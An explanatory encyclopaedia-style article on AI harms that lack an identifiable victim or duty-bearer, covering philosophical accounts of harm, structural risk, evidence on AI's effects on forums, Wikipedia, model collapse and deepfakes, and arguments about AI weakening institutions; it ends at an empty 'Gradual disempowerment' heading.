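# AI harms without an identifiable victim or duty-bearer

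## What it means for a harm to have no victim or no duty-bearer

Most law, and much of everyday morality, treats harm as something one party does to another: a driver injures a cyclist, or a firm cheats a customer. Some of the harms attributed to artificial intelligence (AI) lack one or both of those parties. For example, public knowledge may become less reliable, courts and agencies may lose the ability to explain their own decisions, and people may slowly lose influence over an economy that depends less on them. In such cases it can be hard to name anyone who was injured or anyone who broke a duty. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether these outcomes are harms in the full sense, who should answer for them, and how bad they are compared with deaths, financial losses and violations of rights.

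*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares natural scientists who used AI with those who did not, drawing on 41.3 million papers from six disciplines, covering 1980 to 2025. A language model trained for the study identified about 311,000 papers that used AI methods. The scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and came to lead research projects 1.37 years sooner, but their papers covered a narrower range of topics. The study measured this by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. Random batches of AI papers spread 4.63% less in that space than batches of conventional papers. The most likely reason is that AI work concentrates in areas where data are plentiful.

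These are associations, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the study shows that AI-assisted work is narrower but leaves open whether science as a whole has narrowed. If most research does drift towards data-rich questions, some disease with poor data will go unstudied, and people who would have had a treatment will never get one. None of them can know this, so no plaintiff could be identified. There would be no clear defendant either, because the chemists who picked a tool that helped their careers did nothing obviously wrong, and neither did the editors who accepted their papers.

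### Interests, harms and wrongs

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a person has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out, as a homeowner does with her roof. Wanting something badly is not enough. A football fan with no bet on the match may long for a win and still have no interest in it in this sense. Feinberg also distinguished welfare interests, the things that almost any plan of life requires, such as health and enough money, from ulterior interests, such as raising a family or writing a book. People have welfare interests whether or not they care about them, so they may have a welfare interest in reliable public knowledge even though few spend their days wanting it.

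Harm is a setback to an interest. A neighbour who fells a tree onto a homeowner's roof harms the homeowner. *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* (Steinbock and McClamrock, 1994) quotes Feinberg's later book *Harm to Others*, which describes harm as the "thwarting, setting back, or defeating" of an interest. On his account, an earthquake can defeat an interest, but only human beings can invade one. He kept the usual legal sense of harm for setbacks that people cause.

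A wrong is the breach of a duty that one party owes to another. Harms and wrongs can occur separately. A baker who opens a better shop across the street may ruin an established baker's business, which harms the established baker but wrongs nobody. A stranger who naps in an empty house and leaves no trace wrongs the owner without setting back any interest she would notice.

The jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave the link between rights and duties its standard form, in which every right in the strict sense, or claim-right, corresponds to a duty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages, and her employer, who owes them, is the duty-bearer. Without an employer, a person may need money but has no claim to wages. An employer with no employee has nobody to owe wages to, though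 a duty to no one in particular, such as a duty not to waste water, may survive. A person who has no duty to refrain from something has what Hohfeld called a privilege. The new baker has a privilege to compete, and the old baker has no claim that he stop.

Some writers count a setback to an interest as a harm only if it is wrongful. *Beyond the individual* (Nathalie Smuha, 2021), a legal study of AI's effects on society, follows Feinberg in using this definition. It suits criminal law, since the state should not punish a baker for taking customers from rivals by baking better bread. But it excludes harms without a duty-bearer, because if nobody broke a duty, nothing wrongful happened and so there was no harm. It is clearer to define harm as the setback alone and ask separately whether it was wrongful.

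### Missing victims

Some harms have victims whom nobody can identify. Suppose a hiring tool passes 40% of qualified men to interview but only 30% of equally qualified women, and 1,000 such women apply. At the men's rate, 400 of them would have reached an interview, but only 300 did, so the bias denied about 100 women an interview. The tool rejected 700 women in total, and on these figures alone, each can show only a one-in-seven chance that she is among the 100. Women in this position are statistical victims. Their losses are as real as any others, but people respond to such losses more weakly. For example, people will spend far more to rescue one child from a well than to cap the wells that will trap someone next year.

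In other cases a list of the victims would be easy to draw up, and nobody on it would have noticed anything. Pricing software that adds one cent to each of a billion purchases takes ten million dollars from shoppers, none of whom has a reason to check the receipt. (Whether a loss too small to perceive is a harm at all is a dispute of its own.)

Other losses fall on a shared good, meaning a good that people can have only together, such as reliable public knowledge or the rule of law. A town can't provide honest courts to one resident and withhold them from the rest, because a court that deals honestly only with her is not an honest court. When the courts decay, a list of each resident's separate losses may be very short, because someone who never goes to court has no obvious loss to list.

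An act can also change who will exist. Steinbock and McClamrock discuss a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a fourteen-year-old has a baby now, when she could have waited. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so waiting could not have given this child a better start in life. Feinberg concluded from a similar case that a mother may act wrongly without wronging any particular person. Steinbock and McClamrock disagree because they think such a birth can be unfair to the child. Any technology that changes who meets whom, including dating software, raises the same difficulty for later generations.

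The statistical victims are the only ones who are unidentified because information is missing. An investigator with a complete record of how the hiring tool would have scored everyone without its bias could name the hundred women. But no individual owns the rule of law, so even a complete record would not identify an individual victim of damage to it.

### Missing duty-bearers

The agent may be unknown. For example, an anonymous account posts a fake recording of a candidate the night before an election. Somebody has clearly broken a duty, but nobody can find out who.

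Smog from car exhaust kills people, but each car's contribution makes no measurable difference, so identifying every driver would not help to establish who is responsible. This is accumulative harm, which appears only when many acts, each harmless or nearly so, add up. Smuha connects it with what political theorists call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to a result. She finds this problem at three levels in AI. Components from several makers interact inside one system. Several people in the organisation that deploys the system shape how it works in practice. Many organisations also run such systems side by side, in networks so tangled that there may be no single faulty cause.

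Everyone may also have acted lawfully. The scientists in the opening case had a privilege, in Hohfeld's sense, to use whichever legal methods they liked. But showing that everyone acted lawfully is not enough to show that a harm is nobody's fault, because people can have moral duties that the law does not impose.

Finally, the nearest cause of a harm may be a machine. Feinberg distinguishes people, who invade interests, from nature, which merely defeats them, and a self-driving car doesn't fit easily into either category. But there are often people further back in the chain of causes. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off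 the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. When systems act more independently, it takes more steps to trace a harm back to people, but they may still be found.

A harm can combine any gap on the victim's side with any gap on the duty-bearer's side. The table gives an example of each combination. Some are real and familiar, and others are hypothetical cases made up to complete the table.

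| | Agent unknown | Many contribute, none decisive | Everyone acted lawfully | Nearest cause is a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Victims exist but nobody can name them** | Secret dumping of a carcinogen in a river | Deaths from urban air pollution | Extra road deaths after a legislature raises a speed limit | Biased hiring tool |
| **Each loss is too small to notice** | Untraceable spam that costs millions of people a few seconds each | Dozens of advertising trackers that each slow a web page slightly | A permitted charge that rounds every bill up to the next cent | Pricing software that drifts upward by a cent |
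| **Loss falls on a shared good** | Anonymous fake recordings that lower trust in all recordings | Unreliable machine-written text filling the web | Narrowing of scientific research | Automated rulings that officials sign but cannot explain |
| **The act changes who will exist** | An untraced hack of a clinic's records that leads it to implant embryos with poorer health prospects | Climate change, for people born in the next century | A lawful policy of using up a resource, which also alters who has children with whom | Matching software that pairs carriers of the same inherited disease |

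Real cases do not fit neatly into single cells. The table lists air pollution for its deaths, but pollution also makes the morning slightly worse for millions of people, spoils a good that a city shares, and affects people whose parents might never have met in a cleaner world. The hiring tool also fits its cell only loosely. An auditor who compares pass rates can expose the bias, and in many countries anti-discrimination law places a duty on the employer, whatever software it bought. Better records and an ordinary lawsuit could at least partly identify both the victims and the duty-bearer, but they would do very little about the narrowing of science.

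### Harm to one person, to a group and to a society

Smuha sorts harms by whose interests they set back, using the example of a biased facial recognition system. If the police stop a man of colour because of a false match, he suffers individual harm, a setback to his own interests. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers with only skin colour in common. The system also causes what Smuha calls societal harm, because it sets back everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including that of a white resident whom no camera has ever scanned. Smuha holds that this harm goes beyond the individual injuries.

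The step from collective to societal harm is the contestable one, because a sceptic can reply that the white resident's interest is just one more individual interest to add to the others. Tan, an AI governance researcher writing in 2023, thought Smuha had left the line between the two unclear, and proposed picturing society as a network in which dots are people and lines are the ties between them. Individual and collective harms damage the dots, while societal harm damages the lines, including those between people whom no AI system has directly hurt.

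That fits political polarisation well, because the loss there is largely a worse relation between groups, but it fits the narrowing of science badly, because scientists could all study the same few proteins and stay on excellent terms. A better test is whether anyone could repair the loss for one person at a time. Money and an apology might partly repair what the police did to the man they stopped, but no payment to the white resident would give her an equal society. This only partly answers the sceptic. It shows that people can satisfy this interest only together, but leaves open whether society, as something distinct from its members, has interests at all.

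The classification matters in practice because European law on AI, as Smuha describes it, relies heavily on individuals to bring complaints, and she identifies three obstacles to their doing so. The *knowledge gap* arises because AI systems are opaque, so people often do not learn that one has harmed them, and those who suspect it struggle to prove the causal link. EU data protection law lets certain organisations complain on a person's behalf, but they too must show a breach of some individual's rights. The *threshold problem* arises when a person knows about the harm but finds it too small to justify going to court, even if the harm to society is large. The *egocentrism problem* concerns people who accept a practice because they gain from it. A user may trade personal data for a free service, but her consent does not protect other people if a campaign uses such data to manipulate an election.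 Societal harm also tends to surface late and is less visible than an oil spill, which makes its causes even harder to trace.

These obstacles all apply to cases where a societal harm also harms an individual, and they explain why that person does not sue. Where no individual is harmed, as with the narrowing of science, even a well-informed, wealthy and public-spirited litigant would have no right of her own to bring before a judge. Smuha looks to environmental law for remedies that do not depend on individual injury.

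### Structural risk

Smuha is mainly concerned with harms that have no victim. The idea of a harm with no duty-bearer entered AI policy largely through Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article of February 2019, which introduced the concept of structural risk from AI. Analysts at the time mostly divided AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes. Their example was the European railways before the First World War, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted.

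The two authors asked what would happen if one agent had behaved differently. With misuse or an accident, a better-behaved user or a more careful engineer could significantly lower the chance of harm. With a structural risk, the danger stays about the same whichever single agent changes course. They compared it to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Structural harm, the corresponding outcome, comes from the way many actors, incentives and rules interact, and no single act explains it.

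The boundaries of this category are unclear. The Uber crash was an accident, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it to show how career and market pressure lead engineers to take risks, so one event can be both an accident and a structural harm. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a definition that covers only risks in which structural causes are especially important would be vague. This vagueness matters less for prevention than for blame. If no single agent could have lowered the danger much, prevention means changing the behaviour of many agents together through regulation or shared norms, which requires an institution with some authority over all of them. Legislatures and courts can do this within a country, although regulators often lack the money and expertise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that no such authority exists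 between countries.

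## How AI can degrade public knowledge

Public knowledge is the stock of facts, explanations and methods that people can find and rely on without working them out themselves. Encyclopaedias, journals and help forums hold much of it, and it also depends on habits such as checking a claim before repeating it. It is a shared good, since a fact counts as public knowledge only if more than one person can find and trust it.

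Degrading public knowledge is different from deceiving someone. If a fraudster clones a woman's voice and talks her father into sending money, the father believes something false and empties his account, but encyclopaedias are as good as they were before. If nobody writes down the fix for an obscure software fault, no one believes anything false, but everyone who meets the fault has to work out the fix from scratch.

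AI might degrade public knowledge in three ways. People may ask a model in private instead of adding to open sources. Models trained on other models' output may lose rare information. Synthetic content that is easy to produce may make it harder to tell what is true. There is good evidence that people have moved their questions from at least one large public forum to chatbots. The evidence on the other two comes mostly from laboratory and survey experiments.

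### Asking a chatbot instead of a forum

A programmer who hit an obscure error in 2021 might have posted it on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A stranger would reply, others would correct the reply, and the thread would stay online for the next person with the same error. A programmer who asks a chatbot may get a better answer in ten seconds, but the next person with that error can't read the conversation.

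Posting on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) estimates a 15.6% drop relative to four platforms that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, including Stack Overflow's Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts. Readers' votes per post hardly changed, which suggests that the missing posts were not just the bad ones. Answers also fell by 22%, from 543,533 before the release to 425,391 after it, according to *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024).

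The decline has since become much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.27 million questions about 30 programming languages, posted between November 2020 and November 2025. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80% below the level projected from the earlier trend. The study also used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python, the site's most popular language. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to under 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

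Han and colleagues conclude that easy knowledge erodes first while harder knowledge persists, but that holds only for its share. Take 100 questions on the old trend, about 15 of them advanced. Three years later there are about 20 questions, of which 54%, or 11, are advanced. So even the hard questions seem to have fallen by roughly a quarter. (This is a rough sum, because the shares come from Python alone and the volume from all 30 languages.)

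The study has no comparison site, so its estimate of AI's effect includes anything else that hurt Stack Overflow after 2022. But Han and colleagues note that Reddit, where people go more for company than for answers, has had no comparable decline, so people have not simply lost interest in online forums.

It is harder to say how much the public has lost. Many basic questions repeat old ones whose answers are still online, so little is lost when nobody asks them again. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites an economic model in which AI takes over the easy tasks, trains on what users contribute, and so raises overall quality. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), earlier research found that the remaining questions are longer and more informative than before. Coding models can also read a library's documentation and run the code, so they rely less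 on old threads than they once did. But beginners have traditionally started with easy problems, and a forum that loses its beginners may later have too few people who can answer the hard ones.

Wikipedia has lost some readers, apparently in part to AI search summaries. In May 2024, Google began showing American users AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the search results, by default, but it did not bring them to the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this delay to compare traffic to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German, and made a similar comparison with French. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. Only about 40%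 of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on readers who had the feature was probably larger. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes how the study measured referrals. According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were down roughly 8% from the year before and blamed generative AI and search summaries.

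There is much less evidence that people write less for Wikipedia because of AI. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared popular articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate well with those it could not. Among articles less than six months old, the ones it could imitate lost about 29,000 views and seven edits a month relative to the others after ChatGPT's launch, though the difference in edits was only weakly significant. However, the gap opened mainly because activity on the other articles rose, while activity on the imitable ones hardly changed.

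*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) studied twelve language editions and found significantly lower page views only in Swedish. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 25 years of English Wikipedia and found that editing peaked around 2007, long before ChatGPT. Just after ChatGPT's release, edits to policy and governance pages fell by 22% relative to article edits, but the long-run trend did not change. Because the study measured policy edits relative to article edits, it would not detect an equal fall in both. The shortage of editors also has other possible explanations. An essay in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out that most of the 2.7 billion people who came online after 2016 live in countries such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria, which Wikipedia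 has never managed to reach.

AI has somewhat reduced how much people read Wikipedia, but nobody has shown that it has much reduced how much they write for it. *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, by 404 Media, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation fears fewer people will write for the site if fewer visit, because volunteers and donors start out as visitors.

### A model of knowledge collapse

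*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of where this could end. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how stocks and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as when one plans to retire. Someone who studies investing gains both at once. She studies for her own benefit, but some of what she learns adds to the shared knowledge that others draw on. If an AI adviser can tailor its advice to her situation, she has less reason to study, so she studies less. Her own decision may still improve, but she adds a little less to the shared knowledge.

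The stock also goes out of date as new diseases appear and markets change. Write X for the stock (strictly, the precision of everyone's shared estimate of the facts), E for what one generation's study adds, and D for how much the world changes in the meantime. The next generation inherits a stock X′, where

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + D.

When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, the effort E needed to keep it level is about D times X², so halving the stock cuts the effort needed to a quarter. (A vague picture of the world goes out of date more slowly than a precise one.) But halving the stock also makes study about 29% less rewarding, because people need general knowledge to make use of what they know about themselves. Whether the stock recovers depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their study when its reward falls by 1%. If the elasticity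 is 2, effort falls to half, which is more than the quarter needed, so the stock recovers. If it is 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is less than needed, so the stock keeps shrinking towards zero.

When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI advice reduces the stock of knowledge without setting off a self-reinforcing collapse. When it is above 4, knowledge falls to zero in any society that starts with too little of it, and in every society once AI advice passes a certain accuracy. People are best off with moderately accurate AI.

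An elasticity of 4 is high, meaning that a 10% cut in the reward for learning would make people learn about a third less. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate the figure for any real occupation. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the economists' research centre, the Stone Center, notes that learning responds less to incentives in professions with mandatory training, such as medicine. It also describes the policy that follows from the model, a temporary moratorium on personalised AI advice and then a permanent cap on its accuracy. It would be drastic to adopt this policy based on an elasticity that the paper has not measured.

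The collapse also depends on assuming that AI adds no general knowledge. The adviser in the basic model knows a lot about the investor but nothing about investing that the public does not already know. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce a steady flow of new general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, although better personal advice still reduces it. The researchers think such a flow is realistic where a machine can check the output, as with formal proofs.

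Mathematics in 2026 fits the extension much better than the basic model. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one of its models, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. The papers added to public knowledge because anyone could read them, unlike a private chat about the same problem. But few other fields have anything like a proof checker, and in most, somebody still has to run the trial or visit the archive.

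A different objection, from Robbins in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, is that the model's generations never overlap. Robbins argues that including older people alongside the young would change the results about stability. A society in which the old go on teaching would presumably lose knowledge more slowly.

### Training models on the output of models

Language models learn from text on the web, and models now write a growing part of that text. Suppose one article in a thousand about a drug mentions a rare side effect, and a model that has learned this exact rate writes a thousand new articles. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the side effect, and a second model trained only on those articles cannot learn about it. Common facts are likely to remain, but each round of writing and training can eliminate more of the rare ones.

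In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each generation. Given a passage about medieval buildings, the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round.

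The main reply to the popular prediction that AI models will degrade by training on AI output is that nobody deletes the human-written web each time a new model comes out. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared what happens when synthetic data replaces older data and when it is added to older data. In a simple, exactly solvable statistical model, replacement made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times its starting level. Language and image models behaved in a similar way. The predicted degradation is therefore unlikely to happen by itself, at least for developers who keep their old data.

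Keeping old human writing preserves what people had written by some date, but it does not supply human reports of later events. If programmers stop discussing new faults in public, the archive of old discussions will remain but gradually go out of date. Some of the existing material is also becoming harder for AI companies to collect. *When Search Eats the Web* cites a finding that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, the programs that collect text for these companies, compared with about 10% of the top million.

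People can lose rare ideas in the same way as models. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2025) simulated a community whose members could learn from the full range of views or, more cheaply, from an AI that gave only the central ones. When the AI was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. The result assumes that AI output leaves out less common views, and users can partly correct for that by asking for them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used another model and found that an AI system which pools information and updates too quickly cannot reliably improve learning across different settings, but systems trained on local or specialised data can. This suggests that several specialised models might be better for public knowledge than one general model that everybody uses.

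### Cheap fakes and the cost of checking

Making a convincing fake photograph once took skill and time, but AI can now do it from a one-sentence description. If 2 in every 100 recordings of politicians are fake, viewers can sensibly take most of them at face value. If 30 in every 100 are fake, a careful viewer must either check each recording or ignore them all. Ignoring them all would mean discarding 70 real ones, so public knowledge would suffer even if nobody believed a fake.

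Politicians can exploit such doubt. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this by showing more than 15,000 American adults text or video reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who did not when people read about the scandal, but the false claim mostly failed when people saw video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when realistic fake video was still hard to make, so video may be less effective against such claims now.

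By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos for the US midterm elections that were made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose it, as Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage to creating deepfakes, including one of a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. Some uses, such as a generated picture of a wheat field, do not mislead viewers about anything important, so the count measures how often viewers had reason to wonder what they were watching, not how many came to believe something false.

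There are good reasons not to be alarmed about AI misinformation's effect on people's beliefs. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's covert Twitter campaign before the 2016 US election by linking survey answers to the contents of each respondent's feed. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. In *Misinformation Reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that generative AI will do little to increase misinformation's influence, because false stories were already plentiful and reach mainly the small group of people who want them, and producing more does not increase demand.

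The opposing evidence is about AI's capability to influence people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI-generated content can be as effective at this as human-written content in experiments. But participants usually read what the researchers give them, whereas most people scroll past most political messages.

The same persuasive ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Like voice-cloning fraud, such a dialogue changes what one person believes and leaves the public record as it was, but here the change is a correction. The result suggests that people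 still respond to evidence, which public knowledge requires. On present evidence, the more serious worry about synthetic content is that people will stop trusting true material, though few studies have measured that directly.

### Where the victim and the duty-bearer drop out

When a programmer asks a chatbot a question instead of posting it on a public forum, people who would later have found the thread lose the benefit of it. Better records would help identify the victims of the biased hiring tool, but not these people, because an investigator would have to know what strangers would have written in a discussion that never took place. There is also no duty-bearer, since the programmer is free to ask whomever he likes and the company that made the chatbot gave him a good answer. This is close to a pure case of accumulative harm, in which many acts that do little or no harm individually are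 harmful together.

Responsibility is easier to assign when models lose rare information, because a developer chooses its training data and can keep the human-written text. But it is unclear to whom the developer would owe a duty to do so. A paying customer might have a contractual claim to a working model, but a patient whose rare side effect has dropped out of the training data probably has no contract with anyone involved, and may never learn that the information existed. The developer also depends on text from millions of people who had no duty to disclose which parts were machine-written.

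Fakes sometimes have an easily identified victim and wrongdoer. Whoever forged the candidate's monologue may have wronged the candidate and any voters it fooled. We can't identify both when fakes erode trust in general. If nobody believes a woman's genuine recording of a crime, she knows what she has lost but can't tell which synthetic videos caused it, and many of those were lawful, labelled or meant as jokes.

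*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that European Union law has trouble addressing such losses because its rules on AI and online platforms mainly target technical risks, illegal content and harm to identifiable people. A regulator could use such rules against the forger of a single video, but that would do little for the woman with the recording, who has to overcome the doubt that all the other videos created.

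## How AI can weaken institutions and human influence

The woman with the genuine recording would be better off if a newspaper vouched for it or a court accepted it as evidence. That helps only if people trust newspapers and courts, which they do largely because whole professions share habits such as checking sources or giving reasons for a verdict. An institution here means the set of norms and values that governs a field such as journalism, law or medicine, while an organisation is a particular body in that field, such as one newspaper or court. Journalism can survive the closure of a newspaper, but it could decay even with every newspaper still open if reporters everywhere stopped checking what they printed.

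There are two main accounts of how AI might weaken institutions and human influence. One concerns what happens to an institution's norms when its members hand their work to AI. The other concerns whether markets, states and cultures will keep serving people once they can function without them.

### Handing an institution's work to AI

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI harms institutions even when people use it as its makers intended, so protecting privacy or removing bias would not be enough. They attribute the damage to lost expertise, shortened decision-making and isolation.

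Suppose a benefits agency buys software to handle the routine claims on which new caseworkers used to learn the job alongside older colleagues. If the software is accurate, the agency hires fewer beginners, and much of what the older staff know is lost when they retire. If it is inaccurate, the remaining staff spend their time correcting its mistakes. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that the agency loses expertise either way. Their evidence that skills fade includes a survey in which office workers reported thinking less hard when they used generative AI. These self-reports can't show what the workers will be able to do in ten years.

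They also argue that AI relies on the past and rarely produces truly original ideas, so an institution that relies on it will stop adapting. OpenAI's model produced new mathematics ten months later, which weakens this part of the argument.

The point about decisions is stronger. People accept an institution's rules partly because they can see them and argue with them. When an insurer's software refuses a claim, the patient may learn only that her bill has gone up, and the clerk who might have noticed that the rule made no sense in her case no longer works there. Hartzog and Silbey's most dramatic example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a warning of American missiles and refused to pass it on. The warning turned out to be a computer error. They argue that software has nothing to lose and no reason to defy an order. But few people behave like Petrov, and how much an institution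 loses by replacing staff with software depends on how often its staff object.

Isolation matters because colleagues who deal with one another learn to settle disagreements and come to share a purpose. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", meaning AI output that creates extra work for whoever receives it. Among the recipients, 54% came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. Because the study measured reactions to bad AI output, it does not show that good AI output drives colleagues apart.

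Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response in January 2026. His abstract, which the blog post *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces, turns on one question: AI destroys institutions relative to what? He is asking for a baseline, the state of affairs with which an outcome is compared to decide whether it is a harm. Perlman thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be, although they admit that real ones have been fragile and ineffective for some time. (His law school has embraced AI, and he disclosed that Claude helped him draft the response, but neither fact makes the question a worse one.)

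The question weakens each step of the argument to a different degree. An agency that already loses its experienced staff every few years has less expertise to lose. Insurers refused claims without useful explanations long before they had AI. On isolation, Hartzog and Silbey themselves rely on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who dated the decline of American civic life to the 1960s. AI could still make each of these problems worse, but a critic has to show how much worse.

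### Courts, universities and the press

Hartzog and Silbey ask readers to imagine receiving a demand for $100,000 in back taxes from officials who can't explain how their software arrived at it. The taxpayer could not check the reasoning, and nobody could tell whether the software would treat a similar person the same way. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where, according to a book they cite, an automated system falsely accused about 30,000 parents on welfare of fraud and left them without recourse. Those parents are individual victims, and the state plainly owed them duties, but it is much harder to list what everyone else loses when a tax office can no longer explain its decisions.

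Some uses of AI in court raise less concern. Lord Justice Colin Birss, a British appeal judge, spoke publicly in September 2023 about using generative AI to help draft opinions (Avery, 2026). A judge who asks for a summary of law he knows well, checks it, and signs reasons he can defend has given up little of what Hartzog and Silbey want to protect. Their argument applies fully only when the person who signs the ruling could not have explained it.

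Perlman's question matters most for people who have no lawyer. A tenant facing eviction may have to choose between flawed advice from a chatbot and no advice at all, so comparing the chatbot with a good lawyer does not help her. It is disputed whether AI helps such people. A working paper by Shah and Levy examined filings in US federal courts by people without attorneys. In Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a commentator who had earlier found little evidence that legal technology helps people sees a hint in the working paper that AI may be getting more people without attorneys to court, but notes that Shah and Levy do not draw that conclusion.

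Hartzog and Silbey worry that university students will skip the effort through which they learn, and that university researchers will drift towards questions they can answer with numbers. The narrower range of topics in AI-assisted science fits the second worry, though the same scientists also published more. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) considers whether better AI would make the skipped learning unnecessary, supposing that AI carries out every task it receives without error. Someone must still choose the task, judge whether the result deserves to count, and answer for it.

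Yao calls it *capacity dissolution* when an institution keeps producing good work while its members lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair it. This differs from losing a skill, since a doctor who no longer calculates risk scores by hand has lost little if she can still tell when a score is absurd. At a university, the first sign might be an excellent essay whose author can't explain its main claim. Teachers can then no longer treat the essay as evidence of understanding. The loss seems repairable, because they could question each student in person instead, but this would take considerable staff time. Yao offers a conceptual argument and does not measure how common the problem is.

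The press had severe problems before generative AI. Hartzog and Silbey accept that the internet had already flooded readers with easily produced information, but argue that AI makes this much worse, because refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it. They add that good reporting requires people who will risk angering the powerful. But widespread fakes could make a newspaper that checks its facts more valuable to readers, although it would still need a way to pay its reporters.

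Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, points out that newspapers survived the move from typewriters to computers. He also thinks respect for institutional roles was already collapsing without AI. His example is the publisher of the New York Times, who in 2020 gave in to a staff revolt against the paper's opinion editor. Horwitz compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. He sees Perlman as asking for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and Hartzog and Silbey as treating the threat as so severe and irreversible that it calls for precaution first. Perlman's approach is better if institutions can recover from a bad decade with AI. The case for precaution depends on institutions being unable to recover, which Hartzog and Silbey assert more than they show.

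### Gradual disempowerment

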